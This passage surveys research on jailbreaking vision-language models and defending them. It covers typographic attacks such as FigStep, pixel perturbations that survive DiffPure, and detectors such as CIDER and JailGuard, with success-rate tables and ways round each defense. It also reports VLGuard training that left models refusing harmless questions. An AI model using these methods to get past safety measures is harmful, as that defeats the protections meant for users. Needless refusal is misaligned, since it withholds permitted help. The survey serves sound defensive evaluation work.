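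BlueSuffix failed on the template attacks, which wrap the request in ready-made text and need neither gradients nor an unusual image. Zhao and colleagues had reported attack success rates of zero for GCG and AutoDAN, which made the text defense look secure. Lu and colleagues blame the rewriter, which they say sometimes fails to produce a suitable rewrite. Its instructions list four kinds of disguise to look for, and a template may not fit any of them. The rewriter is also a language model that takes the attacker's text as input, so a template that manipulates the protected model might manipulate the rewriter too.

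Lu and colleagues had an interest in showing that BlueSuffix was weak, and they chose the judge, a LLaVA-based model. But their results don't always favor their own defense. On LLaVA, FigStep succeeded 18% of the time against their defense and 6% against BlueSuffix. On MM-SafetyBench, using pictures containing harmful keywords, they measured an average attack success rate of 4% with BlueSuffix, down from 29% without a defense. These results make it less likely that BlueSuffix's low rates come only from training against GPT-4o's verdicts.

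### What DiffPure removes, and what it costs

Most studies of DiffPure on vision-language models use attacks meant to produce a wrong description rather than a jailbreak. For example, the attacker alters a photograph of wolves so that the model describes a bathroom. In *CODEFEND*, Zhu, Hua and colleagues (2025) tested images from two such attacks on BLIP-2, an open model. Without a defense, the model gave the attacker's description 100% of the time for one attack and 95% for the other. With DiffPure, both rates fell to zero, as they did on MiniGPT-4.

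The purified images were also harder for the models to use. Zhu and colleagues scored captions of unaltered images by similarity in meaning, and DiffPure lowered LLaVA-1.5's score from 95.1 to 79.5. Their own system, CoDefend, fine-tunes an image-editing diffusion model on pairs of attacked and clean images and adds a learned prefix to the user's question. It also reduced the targeted attacks' success rate to zero, while LLaVA-1.5 scored 91.1 on unaltered images. But all the attacks were static, and Zhu and colleagues tested only captioning and questions about images, not jailbreaks.

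Zhao and colleagues' check on harmless use could easily have missed this loss of quality, because a model can answer the questions without using the pictures. They took 500 questions from AlpacaEval, a test for text-only models, and attached a harmless picture to each. The share of satisfactory answers fell only from 81.6% to 78.0% with BlueSuffix. On LLaVA-Bench, whose questions are about images, Lu and colleagues found that BlueSuffix lowered LLaVA's accuracy from 54.5% to 49.1%. Such losses limit how much noise an operator can add to strengthen the purifier.

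### Perturbations that survive purification

Two attacks from 2026 show that purification doesn't remove every perturbation. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) built the first, *SGHA-Attack*, without adapting it to any purifier. They tune the image on a public image encoder, keeping it within 8/255 of the original, and then show it to other models. Earlier attacks of this type compare the image with a single target, and only at the encoder's last layer. SGHA-Attack compares it with several generated pictures of the target, and also does so at intermediate layers. Wang and colleagues expected this to spread the target's meaning through the image instead of leaving it in fragile, fine-grained noise.

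They paired each of 1,000 photographs with an unrelated description and had GPT-4 judge whether each model gave that description. The table shows the success rates in percent.

| Model | No defense | JPEG compression | DiffPure |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniDiffuser | 89.4 | 77.1 | 27.2 |
| BLIP-2 | 94.7 | 27.4 | 18.5 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 95.6 | 24.2 | 16.2 |
| LLaVA | 96.4 | 38.1 | 11.9 |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 73.4 | 15.8 | 3.8 |

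The attack lost about seven-eighths of its success on LLaVA under purification, so Wang and colleagues are generous in calling it robust. On a looser measure that counts any wrong description, its rate after DiffPure was 37.4%. The purifier may have caused some of those errors by damaging the picture, but an older attack scored 18.1% on the same measure, so damage alone probably explains no more than half.

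The second attack, *PureProof* (2026), accounts for the purifier during optimization. At each step, it adds a random amount of noise to the image and has a diffusion model estimate the clean picture in a single pass. It then adjusts the pixels so that this estimate resembles the target. To keep the random noise from misdirecting the optimization, it adds fresh noise to the estimate several times and averages the results. The attacker uses a public diffusion model and public image encoders, and doesn't need access to the real purifier or the model under attack.

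According to Paper Notes' online summary of *PureProof*, the attack produced the intended description in 12.3% of cases on LLaVA-1.5 after DiffPure, and in 11% on GPT-5. Including partly wrong descriptions raises these figures to 76.8% and 77%. Older attacks that ignored the purifier never produced the full target description. The supplement to *PureProof* includes a picture of a chameleon that GPT-5 described as a bathroom sink area, even after purification.

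The 11.9% for SGHA-Attack and the 12.3% for PureProof aren't comparable. PureProof changes pixels by up to 16/255, twice SGHA-Attack's limit, and its success criterion appears stricter. An older attack, COA, reached 10.8% on LLaVA after DiffPure in Wang and colleagues' test but 0% in PureProof's.

PureProof's results also show that testing a purifier with exact gradients can make it look stronger than it is. Its designers adapted DiffGrad, which computes reliable gradients through the whole purification process, to the same task. On LLaVA-1.5 with DiffPure, the descriptions DiffGrad produced had a similarity of 0.50 to the target, compared with 0.60 for PureProof. The designers attribute the gap to the purifier's randomness, which DiffGrad doesn't smooth out.

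### Why a wrong description is not a jailbreak

Neither attack tried to obtain a forbidden answer, which is harder than making a model misidentify a picture. In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) explain that a jailbreak has to make a model break its rules, whereas a model that misidentifies a picture may give a false answer while following them. They note that perturbations for misidentification transfer consistently from public encoders to commercial models, because different encoders represent pictures in similar ways, but that image jailbreaks transfer unreliably. With perturbations of 8/255 and no purifier, they got Grok 4.2 to name the wrong public figure of their choice in 54.4% of 90 attempts. The rate for Gemini 3.1 Pro was 22.2%.

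The 12% rate at which wrong descriptions survive therefore can't be used as a jailbreak rate. To make a model describe an image as a bathroom, an attacker has to move the image's overall representation toward that of a familiar kind of picture. For a jailbreak, the perturbation also has to overcome the language model's training to refuse, and the warning BlueSuffix adds to the text makes this harder.

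The boundary isn't perfectly sharp, however, because a model may refuse a request based on what it detects in an image. Zhang and colleagues took ten explicit photographs that three image generators had refused to turn into cartoons, and perturbed them to resemble dolls or teddy bears. The generators then accepted between 70% and 100% of the requests, depending on the generator and the toy. If such a perturbation survived purification, it could get an image past a content rule without making the model disregard the rule.

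### When an attacker has to leave the pixels

DiffPure alone doesn't rule out pixel attacks, because its gradient is available and some perturbations survive it. But an attacker who can type a question has little reason to run a difficult optimization through a diffusion model, since AutoDAN's prompts succeeded 80% of the time with or without the purifier.

The same holds for the complete BlueSuffix system when the attacker has the protected model's weights. The attacker can still backpropagate from the answer to the pixels, which the adaptive test didn't include. That attack may or may not work, but template text already succeeds 65% of the time on LLaVA and takes almost no effort.

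Attackers without the weights must tune the image on another model and hope that it transfers. On Gemini 1.5 Flash without a defense, VAA images from open models succeeded between 2.5% and 10% of the time. BAP transferred much better, at about 41%, but DiffPure alone cut that to below 3%. These attackers may have to switch to text or visible content, at least until someone adapts a method like PureProof to jailbreaks.

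Converting the image to a caption further restricts attacks through its pixels, even when the attacker has full access, because the jailbreak would have to work through the caption's words alone.

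## CIDER: a denoising detector tested on optimized images

CIDER, a detector from Xu and colleagues, uses denoising only to decide whether to refuse, whereas BlueSuffix gives the model a denoised image. CIDER targets optimized pixel perturbations and doesn't need access to the protected model's weights.

### The detection rule

Two encoders turn the question and the image into lists of numbers, E_text and E_img. CIDER compares the lists by their cosine similarity:

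s = (E_text · E_img) / (‖E_text‖ ‖E_img‖)

The result is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction and close to 0 when they are unrelated. Xu and colleagues use the encoders of LLaVA-v1.5-7B no matter which model they are protecting.

They had found that images tuned for jailbreaking are more similar to harmful questions than ordinary photographs are. But similarity also varies a lot from one question to the next, so no fixed limit on s separates the two groups well. CIDER therefore looks at how far s falls during denoising:

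1. Compute the similarity s₀ between the question and the uploaded image.
2. Run a diffusion denoiser on a copy of the image for 350 iterations, and compute the similarity again after every 50. This gives seven more values, s₅₀ to s₃₅₀.
3. Refuse if s₀ − s_k is greater than a threshold τ for any of the seven.
4. Otherwise, pass the original image and the question to the model.

Xu and colleagues chose τ so that 95% of clean images passed in a sample that paired five ImageNet photographs with 40 harmful questions. The 5% false-alarm rate therefore comes from a small sample that doesn't reflect how most people use an assistant.

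### A worked example

The similarity values in this example are invented. Suppose τ is 0.020 and a developer has trained the model to refuse requests for pancake recipes. One user types a request for a pancake recipe and attaches an optimized image. Another types a neutral question and attaches a white image with the same request written in large black letters.

| Denoising iterations | Optimized image | Fall | Readable text | Fall |
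|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.240 | – | 0.310 | – |
| 50 | 0.234 | 0.006 | 0.309 | 0.001 |
| 100 | 0.226 | 0.014 | 0.311 | −0.001 |
| 150 | 0.217 | 0.023 | 0.308 | 0.002 |
| 350 | 0.205 | 0.035 | 0.305 | 0.005 |

The optimized image crosses the threshold at 150 iterations, so CIDER refuses. The picture of text starts with a higher similarity, which hardly drops, so CIDER lets the picture through.

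The readable-text columns are predictions from the rule, not measurements. Large letters should survive the denoiser, and if they do, the similarity should stay about the same whatever the letters spell.

### Results on optimized images

For the main test, Xu and colleagues paired 160 HarmBench requests with the universal images from Qi and colleagues. They report that CIDER detected 79.69% of 800 pairs. No whole number of pairs out of 800 gives that percentage, but 510 out of 640 does, which would mean four images per request instead of five. With either number, the test varied the requests far more than the attack.

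The attack's success rate fell from 60% to 0% on LLaVA-v1.5-7B and from 57% to 9% on MiniGPT-4. CIDER detected 93.87% of the ImgJP pairs, and that attack's success rate on LLaVA fell from 61% to 3.5%. When the requests came from RedTeam-2K, CIDER detected 81.37%, but MiniGPT-4 still gave harmful answers to 15.63%.

The zero attack success rate for LLaVA is hard to explain. About a fifth of the pairs got past the detector, and if those had succeeded at the usual 60%, the overall rate would have been around 12%. LLaVA must have refused every pair that CIDER missed, and Xu and colleagues don't say why.

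These attacks were also static. Qi and colleagues made their images before CIDER existed, and Xu and colleagues didn't try adding the fall in similarity to the attacker's loss. In *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) ran a similar kind of attack against HiddenDetect, a detector that also thresholds a cosine similarity, but one computed inside the language model. They optimized text prompts to get both a harmful answer and a low detector score, and 90% of attempts on the language model Vicuna achieved both. CIDER's 80% detection rate doesn't measure how well it would withstand an attack like this.

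### Denoising without refusing

Xu and colleagues also tried a version that gives the model the denoised image instead of refusing. It kept nearly all of the model's performance on ordinary tasks but lost much of the protection. They concluded that denoising reduces the harmful information in an image without eliminating it.

The experiment shows that denoising alone is a poor defense. But some of the attacks that still succeeded may not have needed the perturbation, as in BlueSuffix's test of DiffPure. In MMJ-Bench, Weng and colleagues got harmful answers from LLaVA-v1.5 for 59% of requests with a blank image and 58.5% with a universal image at 16/255. Even a perfect denoiser would not have prevented most of those answers.

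By the same figures, much of CIDER's success on LLaVA comes from refusing requests that would have worked without any attack. An attacker whose optimized image triggers a refusal could attach a blank image instead. Neither paper reports how CIDER handles blank images, but these would probably pass because a denoiser has very little to remove from them.

Refusals also lower performance on ordinary image questions. Xu and colleagues found a drop of about 30% on MM-Vet, a test of such questions, and MMJ-Bench reported losses from 14% on LLaVA-v1.6 to 51% on InstructBLIP. These losses are far larger than a 5% false-alarm rate would suggest, and the calibration may be the reason. An ordinary question usually describes its picture, so the similarity between them can fall when denoising removes detail. A harmful question paired with a random photograph has a lower similarity to begin with, so denoising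 has less room to reduce it.

CIDER barely affected scores on MM-Vet's questions about reading text, but it lowered scores for recognition and general knowledge the most. This fits the prediction that pictures of text pass the detector.

### Two later runs on readable text

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues ran CIDER's official code on three collections of jailbreak images, including typographic and generated images. They measured the probability that CIDER rates a random attack as more suspicious than a random harmless input, where guessing would give 0.5. CIDER scored between 0.61 and 0.69, slightly better than the rule suggests. But the harmless inputs came from MM-Vet, whose images differ from the attack images in many ways, so the scores may reflect those differences instead of CIDER's ability to detect attacks. CIDER wrongly flagged 12.4% of harmless inputs that looked suspicious.

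In a second test, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026, *Blind, Not Weak*) drew harmful requests as images in six ways and compared them with harmless requests also drawn as images. The detector scored 0.515, almost exactly chance. At a threshold that flagged 5% of the harmless images, it caught 1.0% of the attacks.

That result is closer to the prediction, but it is weak evidence about CIDER itself. Zhang, Wang and colleagues wrote their own version with a different denoiser and later found that it compared the wrong kind of embeddings. They fixed the error but did not repeat the test, and they say the scores are not evidence about the published method.

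### How MMJ-Bench divided the attacks

In their benchmark, Weng and colleagues tested six attacks and four defenses on six open models, using 200 HarmBench requests. Two of the four researchers, Yue Xu and Wenjie Wang, also designed CIDER, so this isn't an independent test of it.

FigStep, MM-SafetyBench and Hades construct images with visible content. ImgJP, AttackVLM and the universal image attack optimize pixels. Weng and colleagues tuned the universal images on a different model from the one they tested, and they didn't adapt any attack to a defense.

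The table gives success rates in percent, averaged over the models and judged by the HarmBench classifier. The VLGuard averages cover only four models. For AdaShield, which adds a safety instruction to the prompt, the table shows results for the stronger version.

| Attack | No defense | VLGuard | JailGuard | CIDER | AdaShield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FigStep | 25.1 | 8.5 | 12.0 | – | 0.9 |
| MM-SafetyBench | 22.2 | 7.5 | 11.7 | – | 2.0 |
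| Hades | 26.4 | 2.9 | 15.5 | – | 2.8 |
| Universal image, 16/255 | 36.5 | 2.6 | 24.1 | 4.3 | – |
| Universal image, 64/255 | 36.6 | 3.6 | 26.5 | 12.0 | – |
| Universal image, no bound | 39.8 | 2.6 | 25.9 | 2.8 | – |
| ImgJP | 42.1 | 2.3 | 20.8 | 2.7 | – |
| AttackVLM | 38.1 | 0.8 | 19.6 | – | – |

No attack has a score for both CIDER and AdaShield. Weng and colleagues tested each defense only on the type of attack it was built for, so the low scores in the two columns come from different types of attack. They could have tested both defenses on Hades, which mixes the two types. They also treated CIDER as inapplicable to AttackVLM, although AttackVLM is a pure pixel attack.

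The missing scores matter most in comparisons between defenses. Weng and colleagues plot each defense's usefulness against its average reduction in attack success "across all attacks", but for CIDER that average can cover only the four rows with a score.

CIDER's results were also uneven against optimized images, the type of attack it was designed to detect. With universal images at 64/255, the larger MiniGPT-4 model still gave harmful answers to 30.6% of requests, down from 44% without CIDER.

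### VLGuard: training the model to refuse

VLGuard is a dataset for training a model to refuse harmful images and harmful questions about harmless images. Zong, Bohdal and colleagues built it from 2,000 images and about 3,000 instructions with answers (*Safety Fine-Tuning at (Almost) No Cost*, 2024). Each harmless image comes with one instruction to follow and one to refuse.

Training on these examples alone made LLaVA too cautious. It answered only 41.6% of harmless but alarming-sounding questions, such as how to kill a Python process, down from 91.2%. Adding 5,000 ordinary training examples raised this to 80.8%. The training images were essential for stopping typographic attacks. FigStep succeeded 90.4% of the time on the original LLaVA, 87.0% after safety training with text only, and 0% after training with VLGuard.

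In MMJ-Bench, VLGuard cut the success rate of every attack to 0% on both LLaVA models. It worked less well on Qwen-VL, where attack success on MM-SafetyBench fell only from 27% to 25%. MM-Vet scores changed little, and three of the four models improved slightly. VLGuard may reduce helpfulness more in other models, since *Safeguarding Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports that the same training made InternVL2-8B overcautious and noticeably less helpful.

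VLGuard's attack success rates of zero seem less likely to hold once the attacker has the fine-tuned weights. Zong and colleagues optimized images directly against their fine-tuned models and measured how often the models wrote toxic text.

| LLaVA-v1.5-7B | Ordinary image | Optimized image |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 39.0% | 49.1% |
| VLGuard, mixed into the original training | 19.3% | 41.5% |
| VLGuard, added afterward | 15.2% | 37.9% |

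These rates measure toxic text rather than harmful answers, so they can't be compared with MMJ-Bench's. Still, the optimized images removed more than half of the improvement. Zong and colleagues claim protection only against attackers without access to the weights, and leave attackers with access to future work.

They also tested TAP, a search-based text attack that their claim covers. Its success rate was 62% on the original LLaVA, and 20% or 34% after training on VLGuard, depending on how they added the data. The search was shallow, so a longer one might do better.

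### JailGuard: comparing replies to altered copies

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *JailGuard*, assume that attacks are fragile. Their detector makes eight altered copies of an input, for example by rotating or blurring the image, and collects the model's reply to each. It then measures how similar each reply is to all eight and scales those similarities to add up to one, which gives a distribution Qᵢ for reply i. It flags the input if, for any pair of replies,

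D_KL(Qᵢ ‖ Qⱼ) ≥ θ

so one reply that differs sharply from the rest can be enough. It also flags the input if the model refuses all eight copies.

On images, JailGuard was right 82.90% of the time. The test set had 600 harmless inputs and 400 attacks, half optimized and half typographic. But Zhang, Zhang and colleagues chose the threshold using 70% of the same data, so the figure is probably too high. They acknowledge that the detector may fail on unseen attacks.

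JailGuard was the weakest defense in MMJ-Bench, where Weng and colleagues used only its rotation version. It needs the protected model to refuse at least some of the eight copies, because a model that rarely refuses will answer them all in much the same way. JailGuard detected 45.5% of ImgJP attacks on LLaVA-v1.5 but 85% on Qwen-VL, which was better at refusing.

The evidence is mixed on whether JailGuard does worse on visible text, which can stay readable after a small change, than on pixel perturbations. On LLaVA-v1.5, it caught 27% of the MM-SafetyBench images and between 37.5% and 45.5% of the optimized ones. On InstructBLIP, it caught 64% of the MM-SafetyBench images and between 24% and 49% of the optimized ones.

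JailGuard is also slow, because the model has to answer every copy. Xu and colleagues measured 53 seconds per input on LLaVA, compared with 7.4 for CIDER and 6.4 without a defense. JailGuard cut the smaller MiniGPT-4 model's MM-Vet score from 0.227 to 0.044, a much larger loss than CIDER caused.

### Judging a defense by the threat it names

CIDER's designers could fairly object that a picture of text is outside the class of attacks CIDER was built to detect. Xu and colleagues say they target optimized perturbations, and they call CIDER's effect on other jailbreaks "uncertain". They also note that text-recognition software could catch typographic attacks, leaving CIDER to handle pixel perturbations. Zhang, Wang and colleagues likewise describe their result as "a threat-model mismatch, not a defect". Athalye and colleagues also judged image-classifier defenses by the threat models those defenses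 claimed to address.

The objection defends Xu and colleagues' claim that CIDER detects most of the optimized images they tried. A reader might also conclude from the fall from 60% to 0% that LLaVA with CIDER is hard to jailbreak, and the objection doesn't defend that conclusion. The paper's title encourages this reading a little, because it refers to detecting jailbreaking in general.

How hard the system is to jailbreak depends on the attacker's best option, but Xu and colleagues tested CIDER against an unusual attacker, one who openly types a harmful request and optimizes an image to go with it, yet never tries a blank image or an image of text. Optimized images make more sense for a stranger who plants a doctored photo that an honest user then passes to the model. That user would ask a harmless question, though, and the paper tested detection only with harmful ones.

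Zhang, Wang and colleagues use a score that is less likely to overestimate a defense. They count a request as broken if any of eleven attacks gets a harmful answer. If a defense doesn't apply to an attack, they use the attack's result without the defense. By this measure, 89% of requests were broken on Qwen2.5-VL. Their flawed version of CIDER blocked up to 9% of the attack inputs, but the score stayed at 89% because at least one attack still worked for each of those requests.

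Their set contained no optimized images, so it did not test CIDER on the kind of input it handles well. A fair test would include both optimized and non-optimized images. Weng and colleagues already had the images needed to fill CIDER's empty cells.

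## FigStep: requests written inside the image

In *FigStep*, Gong, Ran and colleagues (2023) wrote harmful requests as text in images and found that open vision-language models often complied. The attack needs no gradient, no access to the model and almost no computing power. Typographic attacks like this are an obvious check on any defense that deals only with pixel perturbations, but MMJ-Bench never tried FigStep on CIDER.

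### Moving the request out of the text

Suppose again that a developer has trained a model to refuse requests for pancake recipes. In a typographic attack, the picture contains the request for the recipe, and the typed message is only an instruction to do the task in the picture. A filter that checks only the typed message doesn't detect the request. FigStep also rewords the request as unfinished text for the model to complete, rather than a question to answer.

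Gong and colleagues proposed two main reasons why this works. First, developers train the models to read signs and documents and answer questions about them, so the models also understand instructions in a picture. Second, safety training centered on text, and the later training on images taught the models what pictures mean but not which ones to refuse. Gong and colleagues described the visual inputs as "semantically but not safely aligned" with the text.

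An older kind of typographic attack supports the point about reading. In *Unveiling Typographic Deceptions*, Cheng, Xiao and colleagues (2024) printed misleading labels on photographs, such as "dog" on a picture of a cat. More visible labels misled the models more, but LLaVA could partly tell the label from the animal, even when its image encoder, used alone as a classifier, could not.

The evidence on safety training is weaker. Gong and colleagues plotted the models' internal representations of harmless and prohibited questions. In LLaVA and MiniGPT-4, the two groups were clearly separate when the questions were typed but overlapped when they were drawn as pictures. In CogVLM, the groups overlapped even when the questions were typed. The plots reduce each representation, a very long list of numbers, to two dimensions, which can distort distances.

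### The 2023 experiment

Gong and colleagues used GPT-4 to write 500 harmful questions, 50 on each of ten topics that OpenAI and Meta prohibit. They read the answers themselves and counted a question as a success if any of five attempts worked. The table gives success rates in percent.

| Model | Typed question | FigStep |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-v1.5-7B | 57.4 | 84.0 |
| LLaVA-v1.5-13B | 45.4 | 88.2 |
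| MiniGPT-4 with Llama-2-Chat-7B | 23.8 | 82.6 |
| MiniGPT-4 with Vicuna-7B | 50.6 | 68.0 |
| MiniGPT-4 with Vicuna-13B | 83.4 | 85.2 |
| CogVLM | 8.2 | 87.0 |
| Average | 44.8 | 82.5 |

The largest rise, on CogVLM, is misleading because that model rarely refused typed questions but handled them badly without a picture, often replying that the image contained no such information. Without CogVLM, the average rises from 52.1% to 81.6%. MiniGPT-4 with Vicuna-13B answered most questions even without FigStep, which left little room for an increase.

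The version with Llama-2-Chat is the best test because that language model did refuse. On seven of the ten topics, the attack's success rate rose from 5.1% when requests were typed to 76.9% when they were written inside the image. The other three topics concerned professional advice, and the model already answered two-thirds of those questions when they were typed.

Counting a question as a success if any of five attempts worked also raised the scores. On a sample of 50 questions, a single attempt succeeded 82% of the time on LLaVA and up to about 60% on MiniGPT-4 and CogVLM, while five attempts gave 92%, 90% and 82%, respectively. If each attempt had an independent 60% chance, five attempts would succeed on 99% of questions, so attempts on some questions must have failed repeatedly. HarmBench's automatic judge was stricter than the human readers, with five-attempt rates of 72%, 72% and 64%.

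Gong and colleagues used the same 50 questions to test which part of the attack mattered. LLaVA here is the 13B model, and MiniGPT-4 is the version with Llama-2-Chat.

| Input | LLaVA | MiniGPT-4 | CogVLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question, typed | 32% | 18% | 10% |
| Question, drawn in the image | 0% | 26% | 4% |
| FigStep's wording, all typed | 60% | 30% | 0% |
| FigStep | 92% | 90% | 82% |

Drawing the original question in an image worked less well than typing it on two of the three models, and LLaVA gave no harmful answers to the drawn question. A gap in safety training for images therefore can't fully explain why FigStep works. The attack needed both the image and the change of task. Gong and colleagues think that models refuse a request for a direct answer more readily than a request to complete a text. The table doesn't separate refusals from confused replies, so some of the failures may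 have been confused replies.

### Why a purifier leaves the words in place

DiffPure's noise can hide a 16/255 perturbation but not large black letters, and the denoiser should restore the letters along with the rest of the picture. Its designers would want text to stay readable, because users ask assistants to read menus, labels and error messages.

Gong and colleagues tested heavy random noise, with a standard deviation of 100 on the 0 to 255 pixel scale, without a denoiser. FigStep's success rate fell only from 90% to 86% on MiniGPT-4 and from 82% to 76% on CogVLM, and it stayed at 92% on LLaVA.

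Balakrishnan, Mendapara and Garg (2026) at Cisco found similar results on newer models. In *Reading Between the Pixels*, they rendered 1,000 harmful prompts as black text on a white background, altered the images and had GPT-4o judge the models' answers. The table gives success rates in percent.

| Change to the image | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Mistral-Large-3 | Qwen3-VL-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
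| None | 6.0 | 18.0 | 74.5 | 43.4 |
| Random noise | 5.1 | 16.6 | 74.4 | 41.8 |
| Moderate blur | 5.5 | 14.9 | 73.5 | 38.3 |
| Heavy blur | 2.7 | 0.7 | 26.7 | 25.2 |
| 30° rotation | 6.1 | 8.3 | 37.7 | 24.9 |

Heavy blur and very small lettering weakened the attack. But blurring every image that heavily would also stop the model from reading honest users' documents, and an attacker could probably respond with larger letters.

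Neither team tested DiffPure alone, and the rival test of BlueSuffix didn't separate the purifier's effect on FigStep from the suffix's. Running DiffPure by itself on typographic images would show whether it leaves the letters readable.

### MMJ-Bench's scores by model

In MMJ-Bench, FigStep's results varied widely from model to model. The table compares them, in percent, with the results for a blank image and for the best pixel attack on each model.

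| Model | FigStep, GPT-4 judge | FigStep, HarmBench classifier | Blank image, classifier | Best pixel attack, classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-v1.5 | 84.0 | 50.5 | 59.0 | 62.5 |
| LLaVA-v1.6 | 45.0 | 26.5 | 31.5 | 33.5 |
| Qwen-VL | 85.5 | 42.0 | 4.5 | 13.0 |
| InstructBLIP | 54.0 | 14.0 | 10.5 | 47.5 |
| MiniGPT-4 (7B) | 19.5 | 6.0 | 60.5 | 51.0 |
| MiniGPT-4 (13B) | 22.0 | 11.5 | 73.5 | 65.0 |
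| Average | 51.7 | 25.1 | 39.9 | 45.4 |

FigStep succeeded on 42% of requests against Qwen-VL, while no pixel attack succeeded on more than 13% of the same requests under the same judge. A test with only pixel attacks would have missed this weakness and ranked Qwen-VL the safest of the six models by a wide margin.

By the classifier's measure, FigStep did worse than the best pixel attack on all five of the other models, and worse than a blank image on four of them.

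MiniGPT-4's low scores are weak evidence about its safety, because the model misunderstood the task. Gong and colleagues had reported scores of 68% and 85.2% for its two Vicuna versions. They allowed five attempts, judged the answers by hand and included questions about professional advice, any of which could explain part of the difference. They too noticed that the 7B version often gave meaningless answers to FigStep.

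MMJ-Bench's other mainly typographic attack comes from *MM-SafetyBench* (2023), which splits the request between the typed question and the image. The question refers to something in the image without naming it. The image may be a generated picture of the subject, the key phrase as written text, or both. In the pancake example, the combined version would show pancakes with the word "pancakes", and the user would ask how to make the item shown.

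In the original tests on LLaVA-1.5-7B, an image containing only lettering raised the attack success rate by more than 30 percentage points over the question without an image. Generated pictures raised it less, and combining pictures with lettering usually raised it most. Weng and colleagues used the combination, which had a higher success rate than FigStep on LLaVA-v1.6 and both MiniGPT-4 models, as judged by the classifier.

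### Reading the words and filtering them

A defender can use text-recognition software to extract the words from the image, then run them through a filter that checks them as if the user had typed them. Converting the image to a caption may have a similar effect if the caption repeats the words.

Gong and colleagues tested this defense and found that it was better at reading the text than at identifying harmful requests. The text-recognition software read the text in 89% of FigStep's images, but Llama-2-Chat, used as a filter, classified only 40% of the extracted text as harmful, and OpenAI's moderation tool flagged 30%. Both filters date from 2023 or early 2024, and a better one might catch far more.

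The filter also needs the typed question as input, because the text extracted from an MM-SafetyBench image may be a single phrase that is harmless on its own. An attacker can also make lettering that the model reads more easily than the text-extraction software does.

### AdaShield: a warning added to the prompt

Another approach is to tell the model to look for harmful text. Gong and colleagues tested this by adding a short warning about instructions in images to each model's system prompt, the standing instructions that accompany every conversation. With the warning, FigStep's success rate fell from 90% to 80% on MiniGPT-4 and from 82% to 64% on CogVLM, but didn't change on LLaVA.

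AdaShield (Yu Wang and colleagues, 2024) develops this idea further. It puts a safety prompt before the user's question and leaves the image and the model unchanged. The prompt tells the model to check both the image and the question, refuse if either is unsafe, and otherwise answer normally. The static version always uses the same handwritten prompt. In the adaptive version, a second language model rewrites that prompt using a small set of malicious examples to build a pool of alternatives. AdaShield then picks a prompt for each new input by similarity, and may add none if the input doesn't resemble the examples (*MTMCS-Bench*, 2026).

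In MMJ-Bench, the static version cut FigStep's average success rate from 25.1% to 3.1%, and the adaptive version cut it to 0.9%. These rates come from the classifier, so the 0.9% shouldn't be compared with the 51.7% from the GPT-4 judge. With the adaptive version, FigStep's highest success rate on any model was 2.9%.

The added prompt's effect on ordinary use varied by model, although Weng and colleagues describe the harm as minimal. On MM-Vet, LLaVA-v1.5's score fell by half, from 0.306 to 0.152. Qwen-VL's score barely changed, and three models scored higher with the added prompt.

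The attack was static, so "adaptive" here describes only the defense. An adaptive tester would look for typographic inputs that the similarity check misclassifies as harmless, or for wording that still works when the warning is present.

AdaShield did less well in a later test by Zhang, Mistry and colleagues (2026), who were promoting a rival defense in *Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting*. GPT-5 judged the answers. The first column gives the success rate of images perturbed by up to 16/255 against undefended models. The last two give FigStep's success rate without a defense and with AdaShield. All figures are percentages.

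| Model | Perturbed image | FigStep | FigStep with AdaShield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 38.2 | 28.0 | 15.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 26.3 | 15.0 | 8.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 22.8 | 11.5 | 6.8 |
| Kimi-VL | 23.9 | 17.5 | 9.8 |

AdaShield blocked a little under half of the FigStep attacks that would otherwise have succeeded here, compared with more than nine-tenths in MMJ-Bench. It lowered scores on a set of ordinary image tasks by only about one point.

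### Lettering spread over video frames

Some models also accept video, which gives an attacker several frames to write on. Wang, He and colleagues compared a FigStep image with two four-frame videos in *Breaking Multimodal LLM Safety via Video-Driven Prompting*, presented at the 2026 CVPR conference on computer vision. One video repeated the image, and the other showed a different wording of the request in each frame. The researchers chose wordings whose frames resembled those of harmless requests. The table gives success rates in percent, as judged by the classifier Llama Guard 3.

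| Input | VideoLLaMA2 | Qwen2-VL | Qwen2.5-VL | GPT-4.1-nano | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typed request, ordinary image | 16.2 | 1.2 | 4.0 | 1.3 | 0.0 |
| Universal pixel attack | 25.4 | 1.8 | 4.2 | 1.3 | 0.6 |
| FigStep image | 35.3 | 31.8 | 25.7 | 22.5 | 14.4 |
| Same image repeated | 36.0 | 34.1 | 29.4 | 28.1 | 15.6 |
| Varied frames | 37.0 | 44.1 | 37.1 | 33.8 | 30.0 |

Repeating the image added less than three points on average. The varied frames added about ten, but some of that gain may not come from using video, because the frames gave the model several wordings of the request and came with a different typed instruction, while FigStep had one wording. The gap also depends on the judge. On Qwen2-VL, it was 12.3 points with Llama Guard and 6.5 with GPT-4o-mini.

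The varied frames made a larger difference against prompt-based defenses. In a separate test, the safety prompt that Gong and colleagues had written cut the FigStep image's success rate from 24.3% to 8.1%, but it cut the varied video's rate only from 38.8% to 35.6%. Wang, He and colleagues then wrote a prompt that mentions video, which lowered the rates to 0.6% for the FigStep image and 26.3% for the varied video. They didn't test AdaShield, but its 0.9% in MMJ-Bench may also depend on attacks looking like the ones its prompts describe.

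### When another attack works better

The pixel attack in the video study, a universal image, barely improved on an ordinary picture except on VideoLLaMA2, and FigStep did far better. In the test of AdaShield, however, perturbed images beat FigStep on all four models.

The attacker's access probably explains much of this. Wang, He and colleagues reused an image that Qi and colleagues had tuned on MiniGPT-4, whereas Zhang, Mistry and colleagues could compute gradients on the open models they attacked. They may also have used different requests for the two attacks. Without a score for ordinary images, it is hard to tell how much the perturbation contributed.

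On some newer models, typed requests succeed more often than requests written inside an image. Balakrishnan and colleagues tested 1,000 prompts in both formats. On GPT-4o, the typed prompts succeeded 35.6% of the time, compared with 7.7% for images using the most effective lettering. On Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rates were 46.6% and 21.6%. The two formats were about equally successful on Qwen3-VL-4B.

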